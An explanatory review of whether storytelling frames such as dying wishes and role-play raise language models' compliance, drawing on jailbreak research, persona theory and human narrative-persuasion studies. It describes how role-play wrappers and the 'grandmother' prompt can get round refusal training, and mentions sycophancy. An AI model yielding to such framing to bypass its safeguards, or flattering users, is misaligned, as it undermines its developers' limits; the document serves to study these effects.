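# How Storytelling Conventions in a Prompt Affect What Language Models Agree to Do

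## The question and the terms needed to follow it

Large language models are programs that produce text in reply to text, and chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on them. The tone of a message and the situation it describes can change a model's answer, and sometimes whether it does the task at all. For example, users tell a model that a relative is dying, or that a life depends on the next few minutes, and then ask for something. In novels, such scenes tend to end with the family honouring the wish, the friend keeping the promise or the hero breaking the rule. The question is whether placing a request in such a scene makes a model more likely to comply, and whether the stories it learned from are the reason.

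A harmless task, such as writing an eight-line poem about a lighthouse, shows what a fair test involves. In the plain version, the user asks for the poem in one sentence. In the dying-wish version, the user adds that they have sat all week beside their dying grandmother, whose last wish is to hear such a poem. In the grief version, the user also says they have sat all week beside their dying grandmother and can hardly think straight, but the poem is for a parish newsletter and has nothing to do with her.

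Holding the request fixed means that all three versions ask for the same eight lines. The match is imperfect because a tactful writer would make the bedside poem gentler, so the story slightly changes the task. Suppose a model wrote the poem more often in the dying-wish version than in the plain one. The wish might not be the cause, because the dying-wish version is also longer and sadder, and it gives a reason for wanting the poem. The grief version has the length, the sadness, the grandmother and a reason of sorts, but no wish. If it raised the rate just as much, the wish would have added nothing. Only a difference between the dying-wish version and the grief version would be evidence of a storytelling effect.

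A comparison prompt like the grief version is a matched control, which resembles the prompt under test in length, tone and request but lacks only the feature the researcher wants to study. Here that feature is a narrative convention, or trope, a recurring story pattern that leads readers to expect a certain outcome.

### How a text predictor becomes an assistant

A model handles text as tokens. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's published account of how its models should behave, defines tokens as units such as a word or a piece of a word. The model's basic operation is to predict the next token. In *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023) write this as a probability distribution, P(wₙ₊₁ | w₁…wₙ), which gives the probability of each possible next token given the tokens so far, w₁ to wₙ. The system produces a whole answer or short story by drawing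 one token from the distribution, adding it to the end of the text, and repeating the step with the longer text.

Models acquire this ability in pretraining, the first phase of their training, when they learn to predict how passages continue in vast amounts of text, including books, news articles, computer code and forum threads. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) gives the example of a story about Linda, who asks a former colleague to recommend her for a job without knowing that he wants it himself. To continue that story plausibly, a model has to capture more than grammar, including what each character knows and wants and something of what the story's author intends. A model's pretraining prior is the set of expectations it forms in this phase about how texts continue. If most deathbed wishes in the training text lead to someone carrying them out, the prior will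 favour that outcome.

A model that has only been pretrained will continue any text, helpful or not. Developers can get rough assistance from it by formatting the input as a conversation between a user and an "Assistant" and letting the model write the Assistant's lines. In post-training, developers train the model further on such conversations, reinforcing helpful and accurate replies and weakening harmful ones, until it behaves as an assistant with rules and a character. OpenAI notes that its models can still continue any input, but it designs them to play only one participant in the conversation.

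A language model trained as an assistant can still readily act as a plain text predictor. When Marks and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 a request for a poem about cats without the usual conversation format, the model didn't write a poem. It continued the request as if it were a stray line in a programmer's notebook file, and produced the rest of the file's metadata.

### What counts as refusing and what counts as complying

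A refusal is a reply that declines the request. Compliance means that the model does what the request asks, fully or in part. Models sometimes say they refuse and then answer anyway, or agree and then provide nothing useful. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026), which proposes a scheme for classifying refusals, therefore judges a reply by whether it carries out the explicit request, regardless of what the reply says it will do, and sorts replies into full, partial and no compliance.

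Other studies classify replies differently. *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025), a study of how users perceive refusals, distinguishes five kinds of reply: direct refusal, refusal with an explanation, redirection, partial compliance and full compliance. It defines partial compliance as general information that nobody could act on, given with no apology or other sign of refusal, and counts it as a type of refusal. Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues (2026), in *Persuading Large Language Models to Comply with Objectionable Requests*, use a three-level scale on which a partially compliant reply gives some of the requested content but withholds key details. A vague but friendly answer could therefore be classified differently in different studies, and comparing their compliance rates is of little use without knowing what each study counted.

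A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to give help it learned in post-training to refuse. The glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) describes it as an attack by the system's direct user, intended to get around restrictions on the model's output. Under this definition, whether a story counts as an attack depends on the user's intent. A person whose grandmother really is dying is not attacking the system, even if an attacker could type the same sentences.

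A test of compliance also needs requests for which the model's answer could change. Almost any current model will write the lighthouse poem in all three versions, so the poem illustrates the test's design but wouldn't reveal an effect. *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks* (2026) points out that role-play can reverse a refusal only if the model would otherwise refuse. Meincke and colleagues ran a pilot first and chose requests that models neither always refused nor always granted.

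In *Measuring Pragmatic Influence in LLM Instructions*, Geng, Abend and colleagues (2026) used harmless requests to measure how social context influences models. They gave models two contradictory instructions, such as to argue only that remote work improves productivity and to argue only that it reduces it. Then they put a short piece of social context before one instruction and recorded which of the two the model followed.

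### Keeping the story apart from the request

That piece of context is an example of framing, which is everything in a prompt that surrounds the request without changing what it asks for. Geng and colleagues argue that much earlier work paraphrased the whole request to make it more emotional or more authoritative. A paraphrase can also make the request more specific or shift its meaning, and then researchers can't tell which change affected the model's response. Geng and colleagues instead keep the instruction word for word the same and put the framing before it as a separate prefix of 3 to 19 words.

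Adding any text may have an effect, so they also inserted nonsense text of similar length in the same place. With no prefix, the five models tried to satisfy both instructions in 75% to 97% of cases. With a nonsense prefix, the Qwen models instead followed only the second instruction in 42.1% of cases, and sometimes used the nonsense as a heading in their answer. Meaningful framing raised the rate of following the framed instruction by 43% to 233% relative to the nonsense control. Comparing framed prompts only with prompts with no prefix would have mistaken some of the effect of adding text for an effect of framing.

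A prefix of at most 19 words that must fit any instruction cannot tell much of a story. Geng and colleagues say their design probably underestimates the effect of narrative framing, which depends on details that suit the particular instruction.

Framing and task can be hard to separate in other ways too. In one experiment in *How Prompts Move Language Model Behavior* (2025), models judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. Only one instruction changed, while the sentences, permitted labels and output format stayed fixed. This isolates a single change very well, but the changed instruction told the model what to look for, such as information that would make the second sentence false. That comes closer to altering the task than mentioning a dying grandmother does.

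*The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks* defines a role-play wrapper as a template that surrounds a request with a persona, a scenario and instructions for the response. For each harmful request, the researchers wrote a harmless one with the same topic, grammatical form and output format. They could then keep the wrapper constant and change only the request, which shows whether the model still separates harmful requests from harmless ones within the fiction. The usual comparison instead varies the story to show its effect.

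### Two claims that can come apart

The idea that story conventions sway language models contains two claims:

- (a) Story conventions raise compliance when the request stays the same.
- (b) They do so because the text used in pretraining links those conventions with assent.

Claim (a) is about how a finished model behaves. A researcher can test it without knowing anything about the training data, by running prompts like the dying-wish and grief versions many times and counting how often the model agrees.

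Claim (b) concerns how the model came to behave that way, and the idea goes back at least to Shanahan and colleagues. They argue that the training text supplies a stock of character types and narrative structures that a model draws on when it continues a conversation. For example, because the love triangle is a familiar trope, a suitably prompted chatbot will start to play the rejected lover. This makes (b) plausible, but the argument is conceptual, and the paper focuses on the raw model before any reinforcement learning. A tendency in the raw model may not survive training that teaches it to refuse.

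A positive result for (a) also does not establish (b). Meincke and colleagues tested classic persuasion techniques, such as appeals to authority or shared identity, across 126,000 conversations with three models. Compliance with requests that the models often refuse rose from 35.3% under the matched controls to 51.3% with the techniques, an increase of 16 percentage points (the difference between the two percentages). This result resembles (a), but it concerns persuasion rather than story conventions.

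Meincke and colleagues say they do not know what causes the effect, but their most plausible account has two parts, either of which could produce it. Pretraining text contains many examples of people deferring to experts and returning favours, and human annotators later reward replies that feel polite, helpful and cooperative.

The same goes for a dying wish. A model might write the poem for the grandmother because it learned from thousands of novels how bedside scenes end. Or it might do so because annotators preferred replies that were kind to distressed users, in which case (a) would hold even if the pretraining text contained no deathbed scenes. Anthropic, the developer of Claude, supports both readings. It says that it trains Claude to respond warmly and empathetically, and also that human-like behaviour seems to be the default result of training on so much data. Other explanations are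 possible, including that a story simply makes a request look more legitimate.

The reverse can also happen. Pretraining might link dying wishes with agreement while post-training cancels the link, and a test of the finished assistant would then find no effect. It is also unclear whether the pretraining text consistently favors agreement, since fiction has plenty of rash promises and last requests that ruin the heirs.

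Testing prompts alone will therefore not settle (b). Stronger evidence comes from changing a model's training data and checking whether its behaviour changes accordingly. One method is synthetic document fine-tuning, in which researchers train a model further on machine-written documents made to resemble pretraining text. Comparing a model before and after post-training can also help, as long as the comparison accounts for the earlier version not yet having learned to refuse much.

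### Where the story places the model

The same dying wish can reach a model in three quite different ways, and a convention has something different to act on in each.

The model can be a character inside the fiction. For example, a prompt casts it as a grandson at his grandmother's bedside, she asks him for a poem about a lighthouse, and the model replies as the grandson. The storytelling convention then affects what a grandson would do. The well-known "grandmother" prompt of 2023, which cast a chatbot as a user's late relative, is another example.

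The model can be the author. If a user asks for a short story in which a dying woman wants to hear a poem, the model writes the woman, the grandson and the narration. The convention of honouring a dying wish then applies to the plot, which can grant the wish without including the poem, as in "He read to her until she slept." Anyone measuring compliance here therefore has to check whether the requested content appears. Marks and colleagues raise the related worry that a model might generate a whole story in which a helpful assistant gradually becomes corrupt, like the hero of the television series *Breaking Bad*, even though the assistant's own character doesn't include that aim.

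Or the model can remain an assistant, responding to a story from the user's life. The user says that their own grandmother is dying and asks for the poem. The user presents this as fact, not fiction, and the model usually cannot check whether it is true. If the wish has any effect, it is as a reason to help. Post-training addresses this position most directly because its training conversations also consist of an assistant responding to a user.

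Some theorists would dispute the line between assistant and character. Shanahan and colleagues say a chatbot is "role-play all the way down", and Marks and colleagues describe the Assistant as something like a character in a story that the model generates. On either view, the assistant position is a special case of the character position. The distinction is still useful because it describes what a prompt sets up, which anyone can see by reading the prompt, and leaves open what happens inside the network.

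Post-training can also still influence a model in the author's position. Marks and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a user's message in which a coin flip would decide between a task the model tends to favour and a harmful one it tends to avoid. The message broke off just before the result, so the model had to continue the user's words and decide how the coin fell. It chose the side with the favoured task 88% of the time and the other side 1% of the time. The same lean appeared across many variants of the experiment, while the model before post-training typically stayed close to even odds. The experiment used one developer's model in an artificial setting, but the assistant's preferences evidently affected text that was supposed to be the user's.

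## Theories of why a story might change what a model agrees to do

The most direct explanation of a storytelling effect is that models learn during pretraining to recognise what kind of text they are processing, because this helps them predict the next word. For example, "She turned the key and" continues differently in a car manual than in a ghost story. Passages rarely carry a label, so a model has to infer the type from the wording, the characters and the events so far. On this account, it treats a prompt the same way. A bare request looks like the start of an exchange with an assistant, who may well refuse. If the prompt sets the same request at a deathbed, it looks more like the start of a scene, for which the pretraining prior may favour agreement.

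Storytelling conventions suit this kind of learning because they are regular. In their survey *Narrative Theory-Driven LLM Methods for Automatic Story Generation and Understanding*, Liu, Joshi and Dawson (2026) recount how Vladimir Propp broke the folktale down into 31 standard events, such as the hero leaving home or the villain's defeat, which follow a fixed order. Around 1960 the linguist Joseph Grimes wrote a program that picked some of these events at random, put them in Propp's order and filled in templates in English or Spanish. If a few rules were enough to generate fairy tales, a network that learns by prediction is likely to learn the same regularities. This does not show that they affect how a chatbot handles a request, and Liu and colleagues list the narrative impact of pretraining among the topics that researchers have yet to investigate properly.

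### Compliance as a mixture of characters

A short formula makes the account more exact:

P(comply | story, request) = Σₖ P(k | story, request) · P(comply | k, story, request)

Here k is a character whose voice the model might write in, such as the assistant or a grandson in a novel. P(k | story, request) is that character's weight, the probability that the reply is in that voice given the prompt. P(comply | k, story, request) is how often the character would do what the request asks. Σ adds up the products over all the characters, whose weights sum to 1.

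In an invented case with two characters, the assistant grants a certain request 5% of the time and a story character grants it 80% of the time. If the prompt gives the story character a weight of 0.1, compliance is 0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 80%, or 12.5%. If a more absorbing story raises that weight to 0.5, compliance becomes 0.5 × 5% + 0.5 × 80%, or 42.5%. Compliance rises by 30 percentage points even though each character's own rate stays the same.

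The formula follows from the rules of probability for any way of sorting replies into characters, so no experiment could refute it and it proves nothing about language models. The pretraining account adds three claims, any of which could be false: that something inside the model corresponds to these characters, that a story works mainly by shifting their weights, and that the model learned in pretraining which stories go with which characters. In the invented case, compliance would also reach 42.5% if the story character's weight stayed at 0.1 and the assistant granted the request about 38% of the time instead of 5%. Counting compliant replies therefore can't show whether the story shifted the weights or made the assistant more willing.

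Bayes' rule, the standard rule for updating probabilities on evidence, shows how strong the evidence from the story must be. Raising the story character's weight from 0.1 to 0.5 means going from odds of 1 to 9 to even odds, so the story must be nine times as likely to appear in a text where the story character is speaking as in one where the assistant is. If post-training has fixed the assistant so firmly that the story character starts at 0.001, the same ninefold evidence raises its weight to just under 0.01, and compliance rises only from 5.1% to 5.7%. The account is therefore compatible with a large effect in one model and almost none in another. That flexibility is a strength but also a weakness, because the theory then needs a separate way to estimate the starting weight.

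Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, tested a version of this odds calculation. They asked a small open model, Llama 3.1 8B, whether it would say things typical of personalities it normally denies having, such as narcissism. Before each question they placed up to 128 sample answers that fit the personality. As they added samples, the model's answers changed slowly, then quickly around the halfway mark, then levelled off. A Bayesian model fitted to part of the data predicted the rest with a correlation of 0.98.

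Llama had already been through post-training, so the result is evidence that context can still shift how a finished assistant weights the characters it could play, and can do so abruptly. It is weaker evidence about stories, because a dying grandmother in a prompt gives much less information about who is writing the poem than dozens of a narcissist's answers give about who is answering.

Some evidence suggests that models also keep track of what kind of story they are in. In *Stories in Space* (2026), Bigelow, Sarfati and colleagues use a general form of the mixture formula, with concepts such as sadness or adventure in place of characters. They gave a model stories one sentence at a time and asked it after each sentence to rate how happy or sad the story was from 0 to 10. In one story, the happiness rating dropped when the hero fell into a hole. The sadness rating rose when he found frightened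 creatures trapped further down, and both ratings reversed when he rescued them. The pretraining account depends on models keeping a running estimate like this, but rating a story's mood is a different task from deciding whether to grant a request.

### From simulators to the assistant as a character

The idea that a model voices characters reached a wide audience through *Simulators* (2022), a forum post by the writer Janus. Janus distinguishes the simulator (the trained model) from the simulacra (the characters and objects in the text it generates), and compares the simulator to the laws of physics. Those laws govern everything a student does in an exam, but we attribute a wrong answer to the student. Likewise, a character's goals and knowledge belong to the character, and the model is the rule that continues the scene from the prompt.

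A predictive model does not aim to make its characters succeed. Janus points out that it would just as readily simulate somebody with the opposite goals, or put an obstacle in a character's way for the sake of the story. One example is the ambitious villain whose hubris leads to a fatal oversight. A model that follows plot conventions should therefore sometimes refuse because of them.

Shanahan and colleagues adopted this vocabulary in 2023 and described how a chatbot's role can change during a conversation. The developer's opening description of the chatbot is necessarily brief, so what the user writes later can extend or overwrite it. They compare the chatbot to a performer in improvised theatre, and illustrate the point with the game of 20 questions. A person who agrees to think of an object picks one and sticks to it, whereas a chatbot only produces answers that fit its previous answers,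 without ever picking an object. If the user asks it to regenerate the final answer, it will sometimes name a different object that fits equally well. Similarly, they argue, many characters are consistent with the text at any point in a conversation, and each new line narrows the range by changing the weights in the mixture formula.

They leave open how far this account still applies after reinforcement learning, the stage of post-training that rewards some replies over others. They suggest that the distinction between simulator and character may start to break down at that stage.

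Marks and colleagues apply the picture to post-trained assistants. In the strictest version, which they discuss without fully endorsing, each post-training example is evidence about who is speaking. An example of a helpful and honest reply makes helpful and honest characters more probable and others less so. A user's story would then also be evidence about who is speaking, but it would compete with a very large amount of earlier evidence from post-training.

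They think this form is somewhat too strong. Claude Sonnet 4.5 won't continue certain extremely dangerous texts even when the text contains no assistant. In one study, under 1% of the features inside models appeared only after post-training, and many of these relate to refusal. They consider the possibility that post-training adds something like a content filter to everything a model writes. If refusal works partly this way, changing the character won't get around it. In the invented case above, the filter would lower the story character's 80% too, and the shift in weights would matter much less.

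Kang, Wright and colleagues (2026) raise a more basic objection in *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation*. For models fresh from pretraining, they accept a mixture formula that sums over possible speakers and their emotions, beliefs and goals. But they argue that post-training makes the assistant's personality largely independent of context. If so, the story character's weight would stay near zero whatever the user wrote, and the pretraining account would fail for the products people use.

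Their experiments support part of this. They compared seven open models before and after instruction tuning, a common form of post-training, on five collections of conversations. The tuned models assigned much lower probability to human replies than to their own, while the untuned models assigned the two about equal probability. This is good evidence that tuning narrows a model to one voice. It doesn't rule out changing that voice, and the personality experiment with Llama is evidence that it can be changed.

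Other work suggests that pretraining and post-training play different roles. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) found that internal patterns for character traits that formed early in pretraining could still steer the model after post-training. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) reports that values instilled in pretraining needed post-training to have much effect on behaviour. Most likely, the story characters survive post-training but start with little influence, and how little has to be measured for each model.

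### Do models inherit plots as well as characters?

Rigby, Saremi and colleagues (2026) extend the idea from characters to plots in *The Storyteller in the Model*. They argue that models absorb stock roles from human stories, such as the hero, the villain and the underdog, along with the build-up and release of tension. In their account, these patterns resurface in replies and, over a long conversation, pull the model away from what the user wanted. The paper is a literature review and reports no new experiments. It also mainly addresses slow drift over many turns, rather than whether a model agrees to a fixed request because of the story around it.

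The evidence Rigby and colleagues collect is indirect. One study they review found that models play virtuous characters well and do steadily worse as the characters become more villainous. The researchers who ran that study mainly blamed safety training. Rigby and colleagues answer that safety training is itself a product of human writing, in which most characters are kind. But if safety training counts as one more effect of storytelling, it's hard to think of any behaviour that would count against their hypothesis.

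They are more careful in their section on counterarguments. They write that training on human feedback reshapes a model so thoroughly that it becomes hard to justify tracing its behaviour to storytelling conventions in the pretraining text. They add that much of that text is technical and instructional, and that skills such as programming probably owe little to the hero's journey. They also acknowledge that none of the studies they review isolates their proposed mechanism in long conversations.

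They instead propose ways to test the idea. One is to train a model further on texts with classic story arcs, train another on neutral texts of the same length, and compare how much each changes on unrelated tasks. If the story-trained model changed more, that would support the theory of inherited plots. They also say what would count against their ideas, such as finding that signs of heroes and antagonists in the replies did not increase as conversations grew longer. That result would be evidence against gradual drift, but it would leave open whether a single message about a dying wish has an effect.

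### Five other things a story changes

Putting a request inside a story may change the request's apparent purpose, the kind of task it is, how well safety training covers it, how sympathetic the user seems, and how many words and instructions the prompt contains. Any of these changes could make a model more likely to comply, even if the conventions of fiction had no effect.

**Apparent intent and likely harm.** A story can give a model information about the user's intent and the likely harm of a request. For example, a model that hesitates to write a letter in another person's name may agree once the user explains that the person is in hospital and asked for the letter. The model is still acting as the assistant, but it now has a better reason to agree. A careful human secretary would change their mind for the same reason, without any influence from fiction. In the formula, this raises the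 assistant's own compliance rate and leaves the weights unchanged. This is probably the most serious rival explanation for the effects of the dying wish and the heroic emergency, because both conventions consist largely of good reasons to comply.

**A change from advising to writing.** When a user asks for a scene in which someone receives advice, the model is writing fiction rather than advising the user. It may reasonably apply the standards of fiction, and its reply then looks more compliant even though the request has changed. The deathbed story that never includes the poem is one such case. A study that counts any finished scene as compliance is almost bound to find this kind of storytelling effect.

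**Gaps in safety training.** In *Jailbroken* (2023), Wei and colleagues proposed an early explanation of why safety training fails, which they call mismatched generalization. Pretraining covers a much wider range of text than safety training, so a model may handle some kinds of text fluently without having learned to refuse requests written that way. If developers trained refusals mostly on plain requests, an elaborate story could fall into this gap, but so could any other unusual kind of text. The models of 2023 are long out of date, so researchers have to measure the gap afresh in current models. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) is a recent attempt to test the hypothesis.

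This explanation and the pretraining account can both be true. A gap would explain why the model doesn't refuse, and the conventions of fiction might explain what it writes instead. The two explanations differ on whether the particular plot matters.

**Agreeableness.** Wei and colleagues also describe competing objectives, where a model is trained for several goals that can conflict, such as helpfulness and safety. If raters prefer warm replies to distressed users, that preference could push the model towards helpfulness. Kang and colleagues treat sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, as an expected consequence of post-training. Anthropic's short tutorial *How AI gets its character*, however, attributes traits such as agreeableness to pretraining and fine-tuning together, so the division between the two stages isn't perfectly clean. Even so, an agreeable model would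 respond to the user's sadness whether or not it expected deathbed scenes to end a certain way.

**Length and extra instructions.** Storytelling prompts are longer than plain ones and often contain implicit instructions. For example, mentioning a grandmother who "always loved the long poems" suggests that the model should write a long one. Kang and colleagues note that tuned models are more sensitive to words that they treat as direct or implicit instructions. In experiments by Geng and colleagues, even nonsense text alone changed what some models did.

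### Telling the explanations apart

Each rival theory predicts a different result from the pretraining account in at least one comparison. The predictions in the table are for a request that the model sometimes grants and sometimes refuses. The wording of the request stays the same, and everything outside the comparison is kept as similar as possible.

| Rival explanation | Prompts to compare | Result if the rival alone is right | Result if the pretraining account is right |
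|---|---|---|---|
| Apparent intent or harm | A dying wish, and an everyday reason that independent readers judge equally harmless and equally good | Equal compliance | More compliance with the dying wish |
| Advising becomes writing | Two requests for fiction, only one of which contains the convention, counting only the requested content | Equal compliance | More compliance with the convention |
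| Gaps in safety training | Two equally unusual stories, one in which convention favours a yes and one in which it favours a no | Both raise compliance equally | The first raises compliance and the second lowers it |
| Agreeableness | The dying-wish and grief versions of a prompt, with an equally distressed user | Equal compliance | More compliance with the dying wish |
| Length or extra instructions | A story, and text of equal length that tells no story but contains the same instructions | Equal compliance | More compliance with the story |

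The pair of stories with opposite conventions is the most revealing test, because the pretraining account predicts that one story will make a model more willing to comply and the other will make it less willing. For example, two folktales could both lead up to a stranger asking for the same eight-line poem about a lighthouse. In one, everybody who shares a verse with a stranger meets with good fortune, while in the other they lose their voice. The stories can match in length, tone and strangeness. A model that continues stories as they usually go should be more willing to write the poem in the lucky tale than in the unlucky one, whereas a model that merely has a gap in its safety training should be equally willing in both.

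In this test, a model might decline in the unlucky tale because a curse looks like a warning of harm, so apparent intent could still explain the refusal. Researchers could check for this by having readers rate how dangerous the request seems in each tale. They could also choose conventions where the expected refusal has nothing to do with danger, such as a comedy in which a proud character turns down every request until the last act.

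More than one of these explanations can be true at once. A dying wish might raise compliance by ten percentage points because the user is sympathetic, five because the reason is good and three because of the storytelling convention, but a comparison with the plain request would show only the total of 18. To separate these effects, an experiment has to vary sympathy, reason and convention independently, so that some prompts contain the convention without the sympathy and others the reverse. It also needs enough trials to detect the smallest effect. Because replies vary from one run to the next, an experiment with compliance near 50% needs over 4,000 replies in each condition to have an 80% chance of detecting a three-point difference at the usual 5% significance level.

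Finding no difference would not rule out the pretraining account, because the story character may start with too little weight for its effect to show. Running the same pairs on versions of one model with different amounts of post-training would help, preferably using harmless choices, which don't depend on refusal training. If the convention shifts the early version's choices and the effect shrinks with more post-training, then pretraining supplied the tendency and post-training suppressed it. If the effect appears only in later versions, post-training must explain it.

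## What experiments with human audiences show about stories and persuasion

Psychologists who study how stories change people's minds face the same difficulty as researchers who test prompts. A story combines a plot with information, emotion and a point of view, and any of these could be what persuades people. *The Role of Transportation in the Persuasiveness of Public Narratives* (Green and Brock, 2000) gives one influential answer, narrative transportation. This is absorption into a story, with the reader's attention, imagination and feelings all focused on its events. The idea builds on the work of the psychologist Richard Gerrig, who compared a reader to a traveller who leaves home, loses touch with parts of it and returns somewhat changed. Losing touch with the real world matters most for persuasion, because a reader absorbed in a story may not recall facts that contradict it.

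### Measuring absorption

Green and Brock measured transportation with a 15-item questionnaire, each item on a seven-point scale, for a possible total of 15 to 105. Readers reported, for example, whether they could picture the events, whether their minds wandered and whether they wanted to learn the ending. The main text was a nine-page account, based on a true case, of a psychiatric patient who stabs a little girl to death in a shopping mall. In another version of the same length, the girl instead gets the giggles when a clown blows bubbles. The average score was 74 for the stabbing version and 62 for the clown version.

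In the first three experiments, students read the murder story and then answered questions about beliefs it implied but never stated, such as how common stabbings are and whether psychiatric patients should be allowed out unsupervised. In the combined results, the more absorbed half of the readers gave answers closer to what the story implied on every set of beliefs. People who already feared violence might have been both more absorbed and more inclined to agree with the story, so Green and Brock asked another 50 students about their beliefs several weeks before they read the story. Those earlier beliefs did not predict how absorbed the students became.

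To show that absorption causes the change in belief, Green and Brock had to change how absorbed readers were, which proved hard. They told some readers to look for words too difficult for a fourth-grade pupil, but several got caught up in the murder story and forgot the task. The method worked in the fourth experiment, which used a milder story about a boy and his dog who are starving on an ice floe until a pilot rescues them. Looking for difficult words lowered the average absorption score from 63.8 to 59.0.

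The word hunt also weakened the story's effect on beliefs about loyalty and friendship. On a seven-point scale, agreement with the story's lessons averaged 4.86 among ordinary readers, 4.65 among the word-hunters and 4.50 among students who had read an unrelated story or none. The story moved ordinary readers by about a third of a point, and the distraction removed more than half of that. However, the word-hunters also remembered slightly less of the plot. When Green and Brock adjusted for scores on a true-false test of the story's facts, the difference in beliefs was no longer statistically significant, but it remained significant with another measure of comprehension. Some of the distraction's effect may come from reading less carefully.

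### How a story might get past a reader's objections

People often think of objections when they read an argument. According to the transportation account, readers absorbed in a story think of fewer. To test this, Green and Brock asked students in the second experiment to go back through the murder story and circle any "false notes", meaning passages that contradicted a fact or made no sense. The more absorbed readers circled about four on average, compared with more than ten for the less absorbed. That fits the theory, but the experiment was too small to show whether having fewer doubts changed their beliefs. Green and Appel (2024) still list reduced resistance among the processes that may result from transportation.

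Stories may also give an audience fewer explicit claims to dispute. *Web-Based Behavioral Intervention Utilizing Narrative Persuasion for HIV Prevention*, which describes the design of a health campaign, explains that this is because a story embeds its message in events.

Another proposed explanation for stories' persuasive effect is identification, in which the audience shares a character's thoughts and feelings. Absorbed readers rated the murdered girl and her older sister more favourably. But Green and Brock found that liking the characters could account for the link between absorption and beliefs on only one of the four belief measures.

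Stories may also persuade because people do not notice the attempt. *The persuasive effects of narrative entertainment* (Rahmani, Montano and colleagues, 2025) describes two versions of this idea. People may choose to watch a drama whose message they would avoid in a lecture, and once absorbed in it, they may stop evaluating the message critically.

### How large the effects are

A meta-analysis pools the results of many studies to estimate an average effect. *Meta-analytic evidence for the persuasive effect of narratives on beliefs, attitudes, intentions* (Braddock and Dillard, 2016) reports the effect of exposure to a story as a correlation, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one. Rahmani and colleagues used standard deviations, which measure how much people's answers normally vary. The table converts the correlations to standard deviations, assuming that the groups with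 and without the story were the same size.

| Outcome | Braddock and Dillard: correlation | Converted to standard deviations | Rahmani and colleagues: standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | 0.17 (37 studies) | 0.35 | 0.32 |
| Attitudes | 0.19 (40 studies) | 0.39 | 0.28 |
| Intentions | 0.17 (28 studies) | 0.35 | 0.30 |
| Behaviours | 0.23 (5 studies) | 0.47 | 0.21 |

An effect of 0.3 standard deviations would move an average person to about the 62nd percentile of people who had not encountered the story. The two analyses agree fairly well except on behaviour, where the older figure comes from only five studies. Rahmani and colleagues had far more data, with 77 experiments and 24,380 participants, but they covered only film, television, radio and podcasts, and their search stopped at 2020. The average effect they found was larger in laboratory experiments (0.32) than in field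 experiments (0.11), and the margin of error for the field experiments included zero.

These figures compare a story with an unrelated message or no message, which is like comparing the dying-wish prompt with the bare request for a poem. In human studies, a matched control is a message that gives the same information without telling a story. Rahmani and colleagues found only 14 such comparisons. Stories were more persuasive by 0.23 standard deviations on average, but the 95% confidence interval ran from −0.13 to 0.60, so the data are compatible with either a substantial advantage for stories or none.

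The medium may matter too. *Impact of narratives on persuasion in health communication*, a meta-analysis of 25 studies with 9,330 participants, found a correlation of only 0.063 between narrative and persuasion. The effect was significant for audio and video stories but not for printed ones, which makes it harder to apply the human findings to prompts, since prompts are usually written. But the lack of a significant effect doesn't show that printed stories have no effect, and Green and Brock used printed texts.

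Comparisons of stories with statistics give conflicting results. *Effects of Statistical and Narrative Health Claims on Consumer Food Product Evaluation* lists earlier studies in which stories were more persuasive, one in which statistics were slightly more persuasive, and one in which statistics had the longer-lasting effect. The meta-analysis *The differential impact of statistical and narrative evidence on beliefs, attitude* may explain the conflict. It links statistics, beliefs and attitudes to thinking, and stories and intentions to feeling, so a story would affect what people intend to do more than what they believe. Intention is the closest of these outcomes to agreeing to a request, which makes the result relatively encouraging for the idea that stories raise compliance. But the meta-analysis attributes the effect on intentions to feeling, which may have no equivalent in a model.

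A type of message that persuades better on average may still do worse in a particular case. O'Keefe and Hoeken (2021), in *Message Design Choices Don't Make Much Difference to Persuasiveness*, reviewed 1,149 studies of 30 choices persuaders can make, including whether to tell a story. The typical average effect was a correlation of about 0.10. The prediction intervals, which estimate the likely range of a new study's result, included both positive and negative values.

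### From changed opinions to granted requests

Most of this research measures what people think after a story, not whether they grant a request. For example, nobody asked the students who read about the boy and his dog to do anything for either of them. What people agree to do can also differ from what they think. A man may promise his dying aunt to keep her house in the family while still thinking it a bad idea, and a reader may come to admire loyalty without doing anyone a favour. Research on direct requests is largely separate. The persuasion principles that Meincke and colleagues tested on models come from that research and are associated with the psychologist Robert Cialdini.

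Charity appeals bring the two traditions closer together because they often describe a person in need and then ask for money. The identifiable-victim effect is the tendency to give more to a specific victim than to an unidentified or statistical one. In *Helping a Victim or Helping the Victim*, Small and Loewenstein (2003) noted that identifying a victim usually means giving information about them, and donors may respond to that information. They therefore tested cases where the victim had already been determined but people learned nothing personal about the victim. They reported that determining the victim was enough to make people care more.

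Later work found a very small effect or none. *The identifiable victim effect* (2016), a meta-analysis of 41 studies, reported a correlation of 0.05. The effect seemed reliable mainly under particular conditions, such as when people were asked for money or saw a photograph of a poor child who bore little responsibility for their situation. In 2024, Maier and colleagues failed to reproduce a well-known 2007 experiment, according to *Sympathy and callousness*, an entry in FORRT's catalogue of replications. They estimated the effect at 0.000, and the upper end of the confidence interval was only 0.003, or 0.3% of the variation that other factors in the analysis left unexplained. Researchers have since looked for the effect in language models, but the human evidence gives little reason to expect a large one.

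### Dying wishes, promises and broken rules

Researchers appear to have run no experiments on whether people keep deathbed promises. The closest experiment measured moral judgment. In *How people perceive the minds of the dead* (Doyle and Gray, 2020), 112 people read about two restaurant owners who died wanting their menus to stay traditional. One owner was conscious when he died and the other was in a coma, and in both cases the son modernised the menu. Participants rated from 1 to 7 how far they agreed that the son's decision was wrong or harmful to his father. The average was 2.87 for the conscious man and 2.53 for the man in a coma.

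This suggests that a person's wishes carry slightly more moral weight if they die aware of what is happening. But both averages are well below the midpoint of 4, so participants on the whole did not think the son had done wrong. The experiment had no healthy owner with the same wish, so it can't show whether dying adds any weight to a wish. It also didn't test the effect of a promise, since the sons had made none.

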